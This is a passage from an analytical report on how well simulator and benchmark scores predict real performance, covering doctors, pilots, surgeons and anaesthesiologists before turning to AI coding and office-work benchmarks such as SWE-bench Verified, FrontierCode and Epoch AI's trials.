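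A 1992 study by Kopelow and colleagues also used actors to assess practising doctors in two settings. Some newer studies use a computer for the test. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, sent actors to clinics in seven Chinese cities. Only 80 of the 268 doctors took part in the second stage, at least a week later, when they treated the same cases on a phone or computer with no time limit. This produced 146 matched pairs of scores.

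Agreement between the two scores was 0.37 for questions about the patient's history, 0.27 for physical examination, 0.22 for treatment and −0.03 for laboratory tests and scans. This measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also falls when scores are generally higher in one setting.

The software caused some of the disagreement. It displayed every possible physical examination, and doctors chose 34% of the necessary ones on screen but carried out only 11% with the actors. Selecting an examination takes less work than performing it. To ask about a patient's history, however, doctors had to search for questions by keyword, and they did worse on screen (13%, compared with 19% with the actors). A simulator can therefore make people look better or worse than they are in practice by changing how much work each action takes.

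### Why people do less than they can

A lack of knowledge can't explain all of the gap. In India and China, researchers sent doctors actors who complained of two or three weeks of cough and fever, which should make a doctor suspect tuberculosis. An interviewer later presented the same case to the doctors openly. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, report that the doctors did far better in the interview, a difference known as the "know-do gap". *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* points out that such comparisons help policymakers judge whether more teaching is likely to improve care. More teaching probably won't help much if doctors already know what to do.

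Effort has the best support. Kwan and colleagues describe a study of doctors in rural India who worked in both a public clinic and a private one. Actors presenting the same symptoms visited them in both places. The doctors were more likely to treat the case correctly in their private clinics. They also followed a checklist of questions and examinations more fully there, ranking among the best in the whole sample, whereas in the public clinics they ranked among the worst.

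Doctors who realise that a patient is an actor also perform systematically better, according to Tamblyn's *Use of standardized patients in the assessment of medical practice*, which puts the detection rate at between 0% and 18%, depending on the study. The room and the queue outside are the same whether or not the doctor detects the actor, so the difference suggests that being observed improves performance. But the doctors who notice may simply be more attentive to all their patients.

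The evidence for **time pressure** is weaker, though it seems an obvious cause. Rethans and colleagues gave doctors unlimited time and also told them to do their best, so their study can't separate the effects of the two. In Nairobi, clinics with more people in the waiting room asked patients fewer questions. But the difference disappeared when researchers compared busy and quiet days at the same clinic, using three or four visits to each of 42 clinics. Crowded clinics may have had other problems, or their staff may have settled into short consultations however long the queue was.

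Evidence on fatigue comes from an experiment in Mumbai, where private clinics open separately in the morning and the evening. Researchers randomly assigned actors presenting tuberculosis symptoms or test results to one session or the other, and doctors managed the cases worse in the evening. Because the timing was random, more difficult patients coming later in the day cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not show whether the doctors were tired or just wanted to go home.

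Boredom is harder to isolate. Beus and Whitman examined three factors related to time and found that none made much difference to the correlation between typical and maximum performance. This is weak evidence against the idea that people fall short mainly because ordinary work goes on for so long. But the result is an average across many jobs, so we can infer little from it about how well someone performs in the sixth hour of watching an autopilot.

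Real stakes can make people do worse as well as better. In Beijing, hospitals gave doctors a share of the money from medicines sold in the hospital pharmacy. Researchers sent actors posing as patients with viral sore throats, which antibiotics do not cure. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when patients were going to buy them at the hospital, but in only 14% when patients said they would buy them elsewhere. The doctors had a financial reason to make the wrong decision, rather than being too tired or careless to make the right one, and an examination would have removed that reason.

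Airline pilots face milder versions of this. Abandoning a landing on a real flight uses fuel and makes passengers late, but it has no such consequences in a simulator. An airline could build some ordinary conditions into a checkride, for example by holding it at the end of a long night shift. Getting pilots to make only their ordinary effort is much harder, because they know that their jobs may depend on the result.

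### Audits of ordinary flights

Many studies linking simulator scores to real work measured maximum performance in both settings. In the gallbladder studies, a surgeon or trained observer rated the operation. A line check is also a test, though it takes place in the air. If simulator scores correlate 0.51 with observed work, observed work correlates 0.42 with ordinary work, and simulator scores are related to ordinary work only through observed work, then simulator scores correlate only about 0.21 with ordinary work. The 0.42 comes from other occupations, and the gap between observed and ordinary work may be smaller for surgeons, who rarely operate unobserved. Still, the published correlations probably overstate how well simulator tests predict unobserved work.

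Airlines use the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a method of observing ordinary flights that is designed to reduce this problem. A trained observer sits in the cockpit and records the threats to the flight, the crew's errors and how the crew deal with both. Crews can refuse to take part, the records contain no names, and pilots face no penalty for what the observer sees. The LOSA Collaborative, which includes the method's original developers, helped write the international guidance published in 2002 and drafted the FAA's version of 2006.

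The audits remove the consequences for pilots because those consequences make a line check a poor picture of ordinary flying. A pilot who fails a line check may have to stop flying until they pass another, so they have a strong reason to follow procedures more carefully than usual that day. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) quotes safety specialists at IranAir as saying that line checks put pilots "under high pressure to fake qualification and capability".

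IranAir carried out its first audit over three months in 2009. Observers recorded at least one threat on 73% of flights, and half of all threats arose before take-off. A threat is something outside the crew's control, such as a thunderstorm or a mistake by cargo loaders. Observers also recorded at least one crew error on 94% of flights, and as many as 20 on a single flight. The most common technical errors involved cross-checking, in which one pilot verifies what the other has done.

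These figures are compatible with the very high pass rates in line checks. Crews catch or correct many of their errors, and an examiner may reasonably pass a pilot who makes a few small ones. But an airline needs more than a pass to learn which errors its crews make when their jobs are not at stake. Audits can provide this information, and planners of evidence-based training have used LOSA data for this reason.

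IranAir changed its procedures and training after the first audit, and a second audit found fewer errors of every type. The changes may well have worked, but the airline set a minimum of only ten observed flights per fleet, and crews may have learned between the audits what observers write down.

The observer can also affect the crew's behaviour, even without any power to punish them. Doctors do better when they recognise that a patient is an actor, and a LOSA crew can see the observer sitting behind them, so audits probably miss some of the carelessness of unobserved flights. An airline could estimate part of this effect by comparing flight-recorder data from audited and unaudited flights on the same routes. The data would show whether approaches were steadier with an observer on board, but not whether the pilots talked to each other more carefully.

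Audits can't show how well a checkride predicts an individual pilot's ordinary flying, because the records carry no names and the observer's notes can't be linked to the pilot's grades. If airlines added names, pilots would have a reason to treat the audit as another line check.

### Effort in an emergency

Defenders of the checkride can reply that ordinary effort is the wrong comparison for emergencies. When an engine catches fire, pilots know that their lives are at stake, and they usually have to keep up the effort only for minutes. If a real emergency brings out maximum performance, then a checkride measures the right thing, even if the same pilot is a little lazy about paperwork on a quiet flight.

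This reply is good but limited. It gives a reason not to apply the zero correlation from the Dutch doctors to engine failures, since a patient's headache does not pressure a doctor into maximum effort. It also fits Klehe and Anderson's finding that effort rises under maximum-performance conditions, though their task was an internet search, which is very different from handling an engine fire.

But pilots make this effort only once they know they have an emergency. Until then they work at their typical level, which affects whether they notice the problem early and sometimes whether an emergency develops at all. According to US accident investigators, the crew in the 2009 crash near Buffalo failed to notice that their speed was falling and broke the rule against unnecessary conversation at low altitude. Both pilots presumably tried as hard as they could once the stall warning began, and the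 right response could still have prevented the stall. If they had paid closer attention to their speed beforehand, the warning would probably never have gone off.

Trying hard doesn't give a tired pilot the abilities of a rested one, and surprise can spoil a response however hard the pilot tries. A pilot who knows the date of a checkride can also spend the week before it studying the procedures, so the grade reflects that study as well as the pilot's ability. An engine failure may come five months later, when the pilot has forgotten some of the material. The "First Look" in the FAA's alternative programme removes only part of this advantage, because pilots can still study at home.

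The reply is therefore strongest for obvious, sudden emergencies with a well-practised response, such as an engine failure during take-off. It is much weaker for a slow fuel leak or a gradual loss of speed, where the outcome may depend on whether someone was paying attention 20 minutes earlier. It is weaker still for a surgeon about to cut the wrong duct, who has no emergency to respond to because nothing has gone wrong yet.

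## Whether a simulator can test judgment as well as technique

A surgeon who has excellent technique and is trying hard can still be about to cut the wrong duct because of poor judgment. In real decisions, though, it is harder than it looks to tell good judgment from bad.

### Converting, diverting and calling for help

During a keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon can convert, which means switching to open surgery through a larger cut. This is usually the cautious choice. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports 45 conversions, 38 of them because of difficult anatomy. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) describe 33 operations with a bile duct injury in which the surgeon converted because it was hard to see. The surgeons discovered the injury in only six. In the other 27, they had made a sensible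 choice but still misread the anatomy, so an examiner who checked only whether they converted would have given them credit and missed the error.

The outcome of a flight is a poor guide to whether the crew was right to divert or wait. Suppose there is a thunderstorm over the destination, and waiting for it to pass works 19 times out of 20 but leaves the crew dangerously short of fuel the other time. Crews that wait will nearly always land as planned, and those that divert will usually learn that the storm cleared, so grading by results would reward the riskier decision. The examiner has to judge instead whether the decision was reasonable given what the crew knew, and experienced captains may disagree about that.

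An examiner can easily record whether an anaesthetist calls for help, but grading that decision also requires judging its timing. Calling at every dip in blood pressure takes colleagues away from other patients, and calling after ten minutes of failed treatment may be too late. An anaesthetist who has confidently misdiagnosed the problem may see no reason to call.

### Why surgeons cut the wrong duct

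Way and colleagues analysed 252 major bile duct injuries, using operation notes, X-rays and 22 unedited videos. They attributed 97% of the injuries primarily to misperception and found faulty technique in 3%.

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and leave the main duct intact. In the most common type of injury (61% of cases), tissue hid the cystic duct and held the gallbladder against the main duct, which then seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. The surgeon carefully cleared the main duct and deliberately cut it, thinking it was the cystic duct. Clearing it strengthened the illusion, because the duct now moved with the gallbladder. On the videos, the surgeons dissected cleanly and caused little bleeding. In 75% of all the injury cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury.

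Way and colleagues say that these errors stem mainly from misperception rather than from skill, knowledge or judgment. They use "judgment" more narrowly than this report does, applying it to departing from the accepted plan or attempting keyhole surgery on an unsuitable patient. This report also counts misreading the anatomy as a failure of judgment, because it is a failure to work out what the situation is. Surgeons don't choose to see an illusion, but they can decide how much to trust what they see, and can check it.

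Surgeons often missed injuries on X-rays when they didn't expect to find one. Of the 43 routine bile duct X-rays that showed the injury, they read only nine correctly. When they took an X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of the suspected injuries may have been more obvious, but the gap resembles the one between pilots' responses to announced and surprise emergencies. Way and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against something one already believes. *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, by Stewart and Way, explores the same explanation in 280 cases.

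The 97% figure depends on hindsight and a broad definition. The researchers knew how each operation had ended and had no comparison group of operations that went well. They also counted cases in which the surgeon damaged an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. Counting only misidentified ducts lowers the share to about 72%, still far more than 3%. Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, reports general agreement that misidentification is the usual mechanism, but bases this partly on the same 252 cases.

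A manual examination such as the FLS leaves out the hardest part of this operation, which is working out where to cut. In the cutting exercise, the candidate follows printed lines. A surgeon could therefore score full marks on the simulator and then use the same good technique to cut the wrong duct in a patient. The multiple-choice part of the FLS can include a question on what to do when the anatomy is unclear, but the wording has to reveal that it is unclear.

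Technique still plays some part. In six of the videos, the surgeon pulled the gallbladder in a direction that lined up the two ducts and made the illusion more convincing. Way and colleagues also warn that other surgical complications are likely to have different causes.

### Certified anaesthesiologists in simulated crises

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers at eight American simulation centres filmed 263 anaesthesiologists managing 284 simulated emergencies. All were board-certified and were taking a simulation course that counted towards keeping their certificates. Each led at least one 20-minute scenario with a computerised mannequin as the patient and actors as the surgeon and nurses. A second anaesthesiologist waited in another room and joined when called, but not before nine minutes had passed, or after 12 minutes if nobody had called.

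The four emergencies were hidden internal bleeding, a toxic reaction to local anaesthetic, an unstable heart rhythm followed by a heart attack, and malignant hyperthermia (a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs). A panel of experts agreed on 16 to 20 critical actions for each. Trained raters then scored the videos.

The median performance included 81% of the critical actions, but in 46% of the emergencies the team missed at least four of them. Some of the omissions were serious. In 14 of the 60 cases of malignant hyperthermia, nobody gave dantrolene, the drug that treats it. In 18 of the 67 bleeding cases, the anaesthesiologist never asked the surgeon to open the abdomen. In the heart-rhythm scenario, the actor playing the surgeon was supposed to ask "Why don't we shock this patient?" if nobody had given a shock after 12 minutes. Almost a fifth of the doctors still did not give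 an adequate shock.

The lead doctors were all board-certified anaesthesiologists. Raters judged their technical performance poor in 30% of the emergencies, and their teamwork and decisions poor in 25%. The raters also judged 30% of the performances to be below the level expected of a board-certified anaesthesiologist.

The doctors had passed the board's examinations and had about nine years of experience on average, yet many handled a recognised emergency badly, which raises doubts about the earlier certificate. The odds of a satisfactory rating were 2.7 times as high for doctors under 40 as for doctors over 50, so skills may fade, or training may have improved. The study included only certified doctors, so it can't show whether they are better than uncertified ones.

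The true level in hospitals could be higher or lower. The doctors were working in an unfamiliar room with strangers, and little depended on the result. But they were also volunteers, younger than certified anaesthesiologists in general and more likely to have had specialist training, which probably helped.

The doctors' willingness to call for help was more reassuring. In 93% of the emergencies, they called before the colleague would have come in anyway. Raters judged the pair satisfactory in 34% of the cases where they judged the lead doctor unsatisfactory. However, the course emphasised teamwork, and a colleague was waiting nearby, free to help. Doctors working at night in a small hospital would probably call less readily.

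### What a checklist rewards

The raters' overall verdicts did not follow the checklist scores from one emergency to another:

| Emergency | Critical actions completed (median) | Lead doctor judged satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Local anaesthetic toxicity | 85% | 57% |
| Malignant hyperthermia | 84% | 77% |
| Heart rhythm and heart attack | 81% | 64% |
| Hidden bleeding | 76% | 85% |

Teams completed the largest share of the list in the emergency where raters were least satisfied with the lead doctor, and the smallest share where raters were most satisfied. The comparison is rough, because some lists were probably easier than others and an action counted even if a colleague did it. But one item shows how a list can go wrong. After diagnosing local anaesthetic toxicity, the doctor should depart from the standard resuscitation protocol by giving less adrenaline and avoiding some other usual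 drugs. Raters saw this in only six of 81 cases.

On an ordinary resuscitation checklist, a doctor who gave the standard dose of adrenaline would have scored higher than one who correctly reduced it. The experts in this study had foreseen the exception and put it on the list. But all actions counted equally, so missing it lowered the score no more than missing a routine step. Johnson and Goldsmith warned airlines that a list can't cover everything, and good judgment sometimes means recognising an exception that the list's writers didn't foresee.

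However, raters agreed less on overall ratings than on the checklists. Reliability between raters averaged 0.85 for the checklists and 0.72 for the overall technical rating of the lead doctor. They agreed least on whether the doctor had performed at the level of a certified anaesthesiologist, the question closest to a certification decision. Two raters disagreed on it in 11 of 39 cases.

### From one scenario to the next

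Eighteen of these anaesthesiologists led a second scenario, and *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) compared their two performances. Scores in the two scenarios correlated at 0.21 for teamwork and decisions and 0.22 for technical management, so a doctor in the better half in one emergency had about a 57% chance of being in the better half in the other. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.3 to 0.6.

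How well people do depends heavily on which case they get, an effect called case specificity. Sinz and colleagues had expected teamwork to carry over better than technical management, but it did not.

It is worrying for patients that 30% of performances fell below standard, but because of case specificity, this figure does not identify a fixed group of incompetent doctors. Suppose that raters would fail 30% of performances in any scenario, and that underlying performance is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.21 between scenarios. A doctor who failed one scenario would then fail another 39% of the time, compared with 26% for a doctor who passed the first, so most of those who failed one scenario would pass the next.

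Examiners can reduce the problem by averaging over more scenarios. To find out how many they need, researchers use a generalisability study, which splits the variance in scores into parts. If every candidate faces s scenarios and the same k raters score them all, then

reliability = P / (P + C/s + R/k + E/(s × k))

P is the variance from lasting differences between people, which is what the examiner wants to measure. C comes from people doing unusually well or badly in particular scenarios, R from raters favouring particular people, and E from everything else. For the ten doctors who faced anaesthetic toxicity and malignant hyperthermia, the values for teamwork and decisions were 1.10, 2.14, 0.42 and 0.81. The scenario part was thus almost twice as large as the part that mattered. Two scenarios and two raters give 1.10/2.58, or 0.43. The other eight doctors faced toxicity and bleeding, and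 their results were worse:

| Design | Toxicity and malignant hyperthermia | Toxicity and bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 scenarios, 2 raters | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 10 scenarios, 1 rater | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 20 scenarios, 2 raters | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Sinz and colleagues conclude that reaching a reliability of 0.70, the usual minimum, would take more than 20 scenarios with two raters. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly seven hours per candidate. They add that extra raters would make little difference.

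That last point holds for only one of the two groups. On the first group's figures, ten scenarios with two raters would be enough to reach 0.70. On the second group's figures, the same two raters would never reach 0.70, however many scenarios were added, because their disagreements about particular doctors don't shrink with more scenarios. Eight scenarios would be enough, on those same figures, if a new pair of raters scored each one. Estimates from groups of ten and eight doctors are far too imprecise to design an examination around, but they suggest that examiners should rotate raters as well as add scenarios.

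Shorter scenarios are another option. Sinz and colleagues cite a test of junior anaesthesia trainees that reached 0.81 with seven 15-minute scenarios, and in *Performance of certified registered nurse anesthetists* each of 61 specialists managed eight emergencies of five minutes each. Five minutes is long enough to see whether someone recognises a problem and starts treatment, but it leaves little time to pursue a wrong diagnosis, notice that the treatment isn't working and change course, which is much of what judgment involves.

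The American Board of Anesthesiology statistically adjusts its oral examination scores for strict examiners and difficult tasks, as Sun, Warner and colleagues (2019) explain. This is fairer to a candidate who gets a hard case, but it can't show whether the candidate happened to get the one case they knew well.

### Decision tests and later work

Direct comparisons between simulated and real decisions are rare. *Simulation versus real-world performance*, by Weersink, Hall and colleagues, studied emergency-medicine residents at Queen's University in Canada. The residents led up to four simulated resuscitations, and over the same year senior doctors rated them on resuscitations of real patients. Raters in both settings scored how far they would trust the resident to work without supervision. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.63. At that correlation, a resident in the better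 half in the simulator would have a 72% chance of being in the better half at work.

This correlation is encouraging and higher than most of the surgical ones, but only 17 of the 28 residents had enough data to include, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.85. The residents ranged from first year to fifth year, and such a mixed group makes a test look more predictive, as it did in the gallbladder studies. Senior doctors may also have trusted fifth-year residents more because they were in their fifth year. *How well do Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education* mentions the same worry about the ratings that American training programmes give their residents. The Canadian residents also had a say in which of their real cases were assessed, and some had only one case assessed.

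Weersink and colleagues found that raters commented mostly on specific tasks in the simulator and more on leadership and overall management in the hospital. They recommend using both kinds of assessment for important decisions about residents, which seems right.

Much larger studies use disciplinary records, but most of them concern oral examinations, in which candidates describe what they would do. In the American anaesthesia board's oral examination, which uses no mannequin, examiners describe a patient, change the situation unexpectedly and ask the candidate to justify decisions. Researchers, including members of the board's staff, followed 49,278 doctors who had entered anaesthesia training between 1971 and 2011. Compared with doctors who passed both the written and oral examinations at the first attempt, those who passed only the written one were 3.5 times as likely to face action against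 their medical licences at any given time, and those who passed neither were 3.6 times as likely.

Passing the written examination alone therefore made almost no difference, which supports the view that the oral one tests something extra, though it is less clear that this is clinical judgment. Among doctors who lost their licences or privileges, the most common known reason was substance use (31%), ahead of malpractice (22%). Addiction could both stop a doctor from passing and later lead to the loss of their licence. Doctors who failed the oral examination at first but eventually passed had a rate only 19% higher than those who passed everything first time, so the large difference comes mainly from doctors who never passed.

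The difference is smaller in emergency medicine. Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the American Board of Emergency Medicine Oral Certifying Examination*, found severe disciplinary action against 1.0% of doctors who had done well in the oral examination and 2.3% of those who had done poorly. The rate for doctors who never passed was between the two, at 1.7%. A poor result roughly doubled the risk, but it would be a bad way to identify future offenders because 93.5% of the doctors had done well, and most of those who faced severe action came from that group.

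A study in Ontario and Quebec tested whether doctors' scores in an examination with actors as patients predicted later complaints to the medical authorities. Communication scores did, even after allowing for the written examination, but scores for problem-solving, the part closest to judgment, did not. However, complaints are a poor criterion for judgment, because patients may find it easier to recognise rudeness than a wrong diagnosis.

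Evidence from patient outcomes is also indirect. American surgical patients had about a 15% higher risk of dying within 30 days if their mid-career anaesthesiologist was uncertified, after adjustment for other differences. But the certification did not include a simulator test, and certified doctors may work in better hospitals.

The American Board of Anesthesiology added a practical examination with simulated encounters in 2018. According to Sinz and colleagues, its seven stations are meant to test communication, professionalism and technical skills, so crisis decisions are still tested mostly in the oral examination. The board's *2025 Exam Results* (2026) lists annual pass rates of 83% to 96% for the oral and practical examinations since 2021.

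### The case for staging decisions

Despite this thin evidence, simulators can plausibly test some judgments better than ordinary work does. Dupre and Naik (2021), in *The role of simulation in high-stakes assessment*, give the example of malignant hyperthermia, which a trainee may never see. If it did occur, a senior doctor would take over, as patients would wish, and the trainee's decisions would remain untested. A simulator can give the trainee full responsibility for such a case.

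Way and colleagues estimate that bile duct injuries occur in about one in 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. A surgeon who did 100 of these operations a year would expect one injury every ten years, so years of good results show little about how that surgeon handles misleading anatomy. An examiner could use a simulator to present the same misleading anatomy to every candidate in one afternoon.

An examiner using a simulator also knows the facts behind each decision, such as which duct is which and what the weather will do. This helps because in real work it is often unclear afterwards whether a decision was bad or merely unlucky. The examiner can also run the diversion problem ten times, with slightly less fuel each time. This can show when a crew stops waiting and diverts, which no airline could learn from its ordinary flights.

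Candidates lose nothing by being cautious in a simulator, so those who know that an examiner is watching for caution can readily convert to open surgery, divert a flight or call for help. A simulator is therefore better at showing whether people can recognise a reason to stop than whether they will stop when stopping has real drawbacks.

Dupre and Naik doubt that simulators are a valid or cost-effective part of a national certification examination, partly because candidates who have trained on the same equipment would have an advantage. For rare but critical emergencies, they prefer repeated simulations within training programmes, alongside assessments of real work. Case specificity strengthens their argument, because a programme can spread over several years the dozen scenarios that a national examination has to fit into a day.

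## How well test scores of AI agents predict their real work

An AI agent's simulator is a contained copy of a workplace, such as a company's code, an office's files and accounts, or a patient's case record. A national examination has to fit its scenarios into a day, but developers can run an agent through thousands of test tasks at once, then reset and repeat them. A program or another AI model usually scores the results, but sometimes people do.

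SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a typical example. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent gets a description of a real problem in an open-source project, along with the project's code from before somebody fixed it. The agent then writes a proposed change to the code, called a patch. Automatic tests check that the patch fixes the problem and doesn't break anything that worked before.

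This test uses real code and real problems, so it is much closer to the job than moving rubber objects on a peg board is to surgery. But it leaves out the maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project.

### Patches that pass and patches that people accept

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch.

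On average across the five models, the AI patches passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the 95 problems studied, but the maintainers would have accepted patches for only about 21%. The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rate by that figure. This raised the AI rate to a little over 30% and left a gap of about 24 percentage points between the test scores and the maintainers' decisions.

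The adjustment is sensible because maintainers' judgments are noisy, but it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the gap could be between about 17 and 30 points.

In METR's study, failing the automatic tests predicted maintainers' judgment much better than passing them did. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 of the problems and found an acceptable patch for only one of those problems. They would have accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed. Assuming every failed patch was unacceptable, the correlation between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer was about 0.46, close to the pooled 0.51 for surgical simulators and clinicians' behaviour. Automatic tests are therefore useful for rejecting bad patches, but patches that pass still need review.

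The tests also didn't reveal a difference in quality between models. Patches by OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and those by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but the maintainers' reviews showed GPT-5 to be substantially weaker on code quality, which includes writing concisely and following a project's conventions. The maintainers rejected other patches for more serious reasons, such as breaking another part of the program or not solving the problem at all.

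METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The models are also old now, and the human fixes were short, averaging about 17 lines. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was shaky and disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

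The gap makes an earlier METR result a little less surprising. In early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found little of this in its sample, but rejecting good patches doesn't cancel out accepting bad ones. An agent could score 60% with many bad patches that passed and some good ones that failed.

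### Writing the reviewer's standards into the test

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to close the gap between test scores and real work by having maintainers write the marking scheme. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version with 150 tasks and reports that it wrongly accepted bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test. For the new version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A patch that breaks any "blocking" rule scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted total of the marks in the scheme.

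The new version, FrontierCode 2.0, also gives less explicit instructions. Cognition contrasts it with a task from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions specify exactly what the hidden checks will examine and how fast the program must run. This is rather like telling candidates before a simulator test which emergency they will face. In FrontierCode 2.0, the instructions may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in similar code nearby, and a good programmer would look for it without being told.

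This made the test much harder, though not equally so for every model:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Points lost | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
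| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.94, so a company choosing between these models would mostly make the same choice with either version of the test. (SWE-2 is an exception, falling from third place to sixth.) But the average score fell from 49% to 29%, so the two versions give very different estimates of how much an agent can do unaided.

A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the patches. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of them must have satisfied all the blocking rules. The share is probably higher because few patches earn full marks.

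FrontierCode still checks a patch against rules written in advance, not against a maintainer's decision to accept or reject it. The rules may be stricter than maintainers are. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because checking had found subtle faults in that change. Scoring human contributors' patches under the same rules would provide a baseline, as METR's 68% did for its reviewers. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks independently, gives the earlier version the verdict "Not enough info" on its page on *FrontierCode 1.1*.

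Another weakness of using public projects as tests is that a model may have seen the code, or even the solution, in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this by using private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The 640 scored attempts covered only ten tasks, with each of eight set-ups trying each task about eight times.

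Repeating the same ten tasks makes the score more precise for those tasks only. If a model's chance of success varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the choice of ten tasks leaves the score uncertain by about 22 points either way, however often the model repeats them. Anaesthesiologists' scores also depended on which emergency they got.

### Two equal models and a gap of 17 points

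Unlike software, most office work has no tests that a computer can run, so Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work by hand. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

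In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff scored the AI agents' results by the standards they use for colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the index in November, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

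The October round had only 11 tasks, so its 17-point gap is weak evidence that the index predicts real work poorly. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks could be off by about 17 points through chance alone.

The small number of models is an even bigger limitation. If index scores and work scores correlated at 0.80 across six models, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about zero to 0.98. The six were also leading models with fairly similar abilities, so range restriction would weaken any observed correlation. AI testers can't easily enlarge the sample because few models are worth testing, whereas airlines can compare hundreds of pilots.

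Similar index scores can also hide real differences between models. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software. An employer who needs a programmer should give little weight to the mathematics score. In the October round, the models' index scores differed slightly but their work scores were equal, the reverse of what happened in November.

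Another test of professional work, GDPx, reversed the order. It consists of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, made with 14 specialist suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they found it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because "real work" covers so many different jobs that a model can be the best at one set of them and clearly second at another.

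The percentages are also a poor measure of how close a model is to doing the job alone. Hong and colleagues say that a score of 65% is still a failure, because they would reject or revise the same work from a colleague. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each. A model's average score can therefore rise for years while almost none of its work is acceptable without revision, and then the share of acceptable work can rise very quickly.

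The finding that no model met the standard understates how much of Epoch's work AI can already do. The staff had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, the models will fail whatever is left, so the finding is true only of the remaining tasks.

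Work for paying clients is an even tougher criterion. Scale AI gave agents real freelance projects in 2025 and found that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Of the failed projects, 45.6% had quality problems and 35.7% were incomplete or badly put together, with faults such as cut-off videos and empty folders. Those agents are well out of date, so the 2.5% is not a good estimate for current ones. The failures are still informative because many, such as missing files, had nothing to do with difficult reasoning, and a benchmark that scores only answers would miss them.

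### Chatbots, doctors and patients

Tests of medical AI often leave out the patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public ten written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

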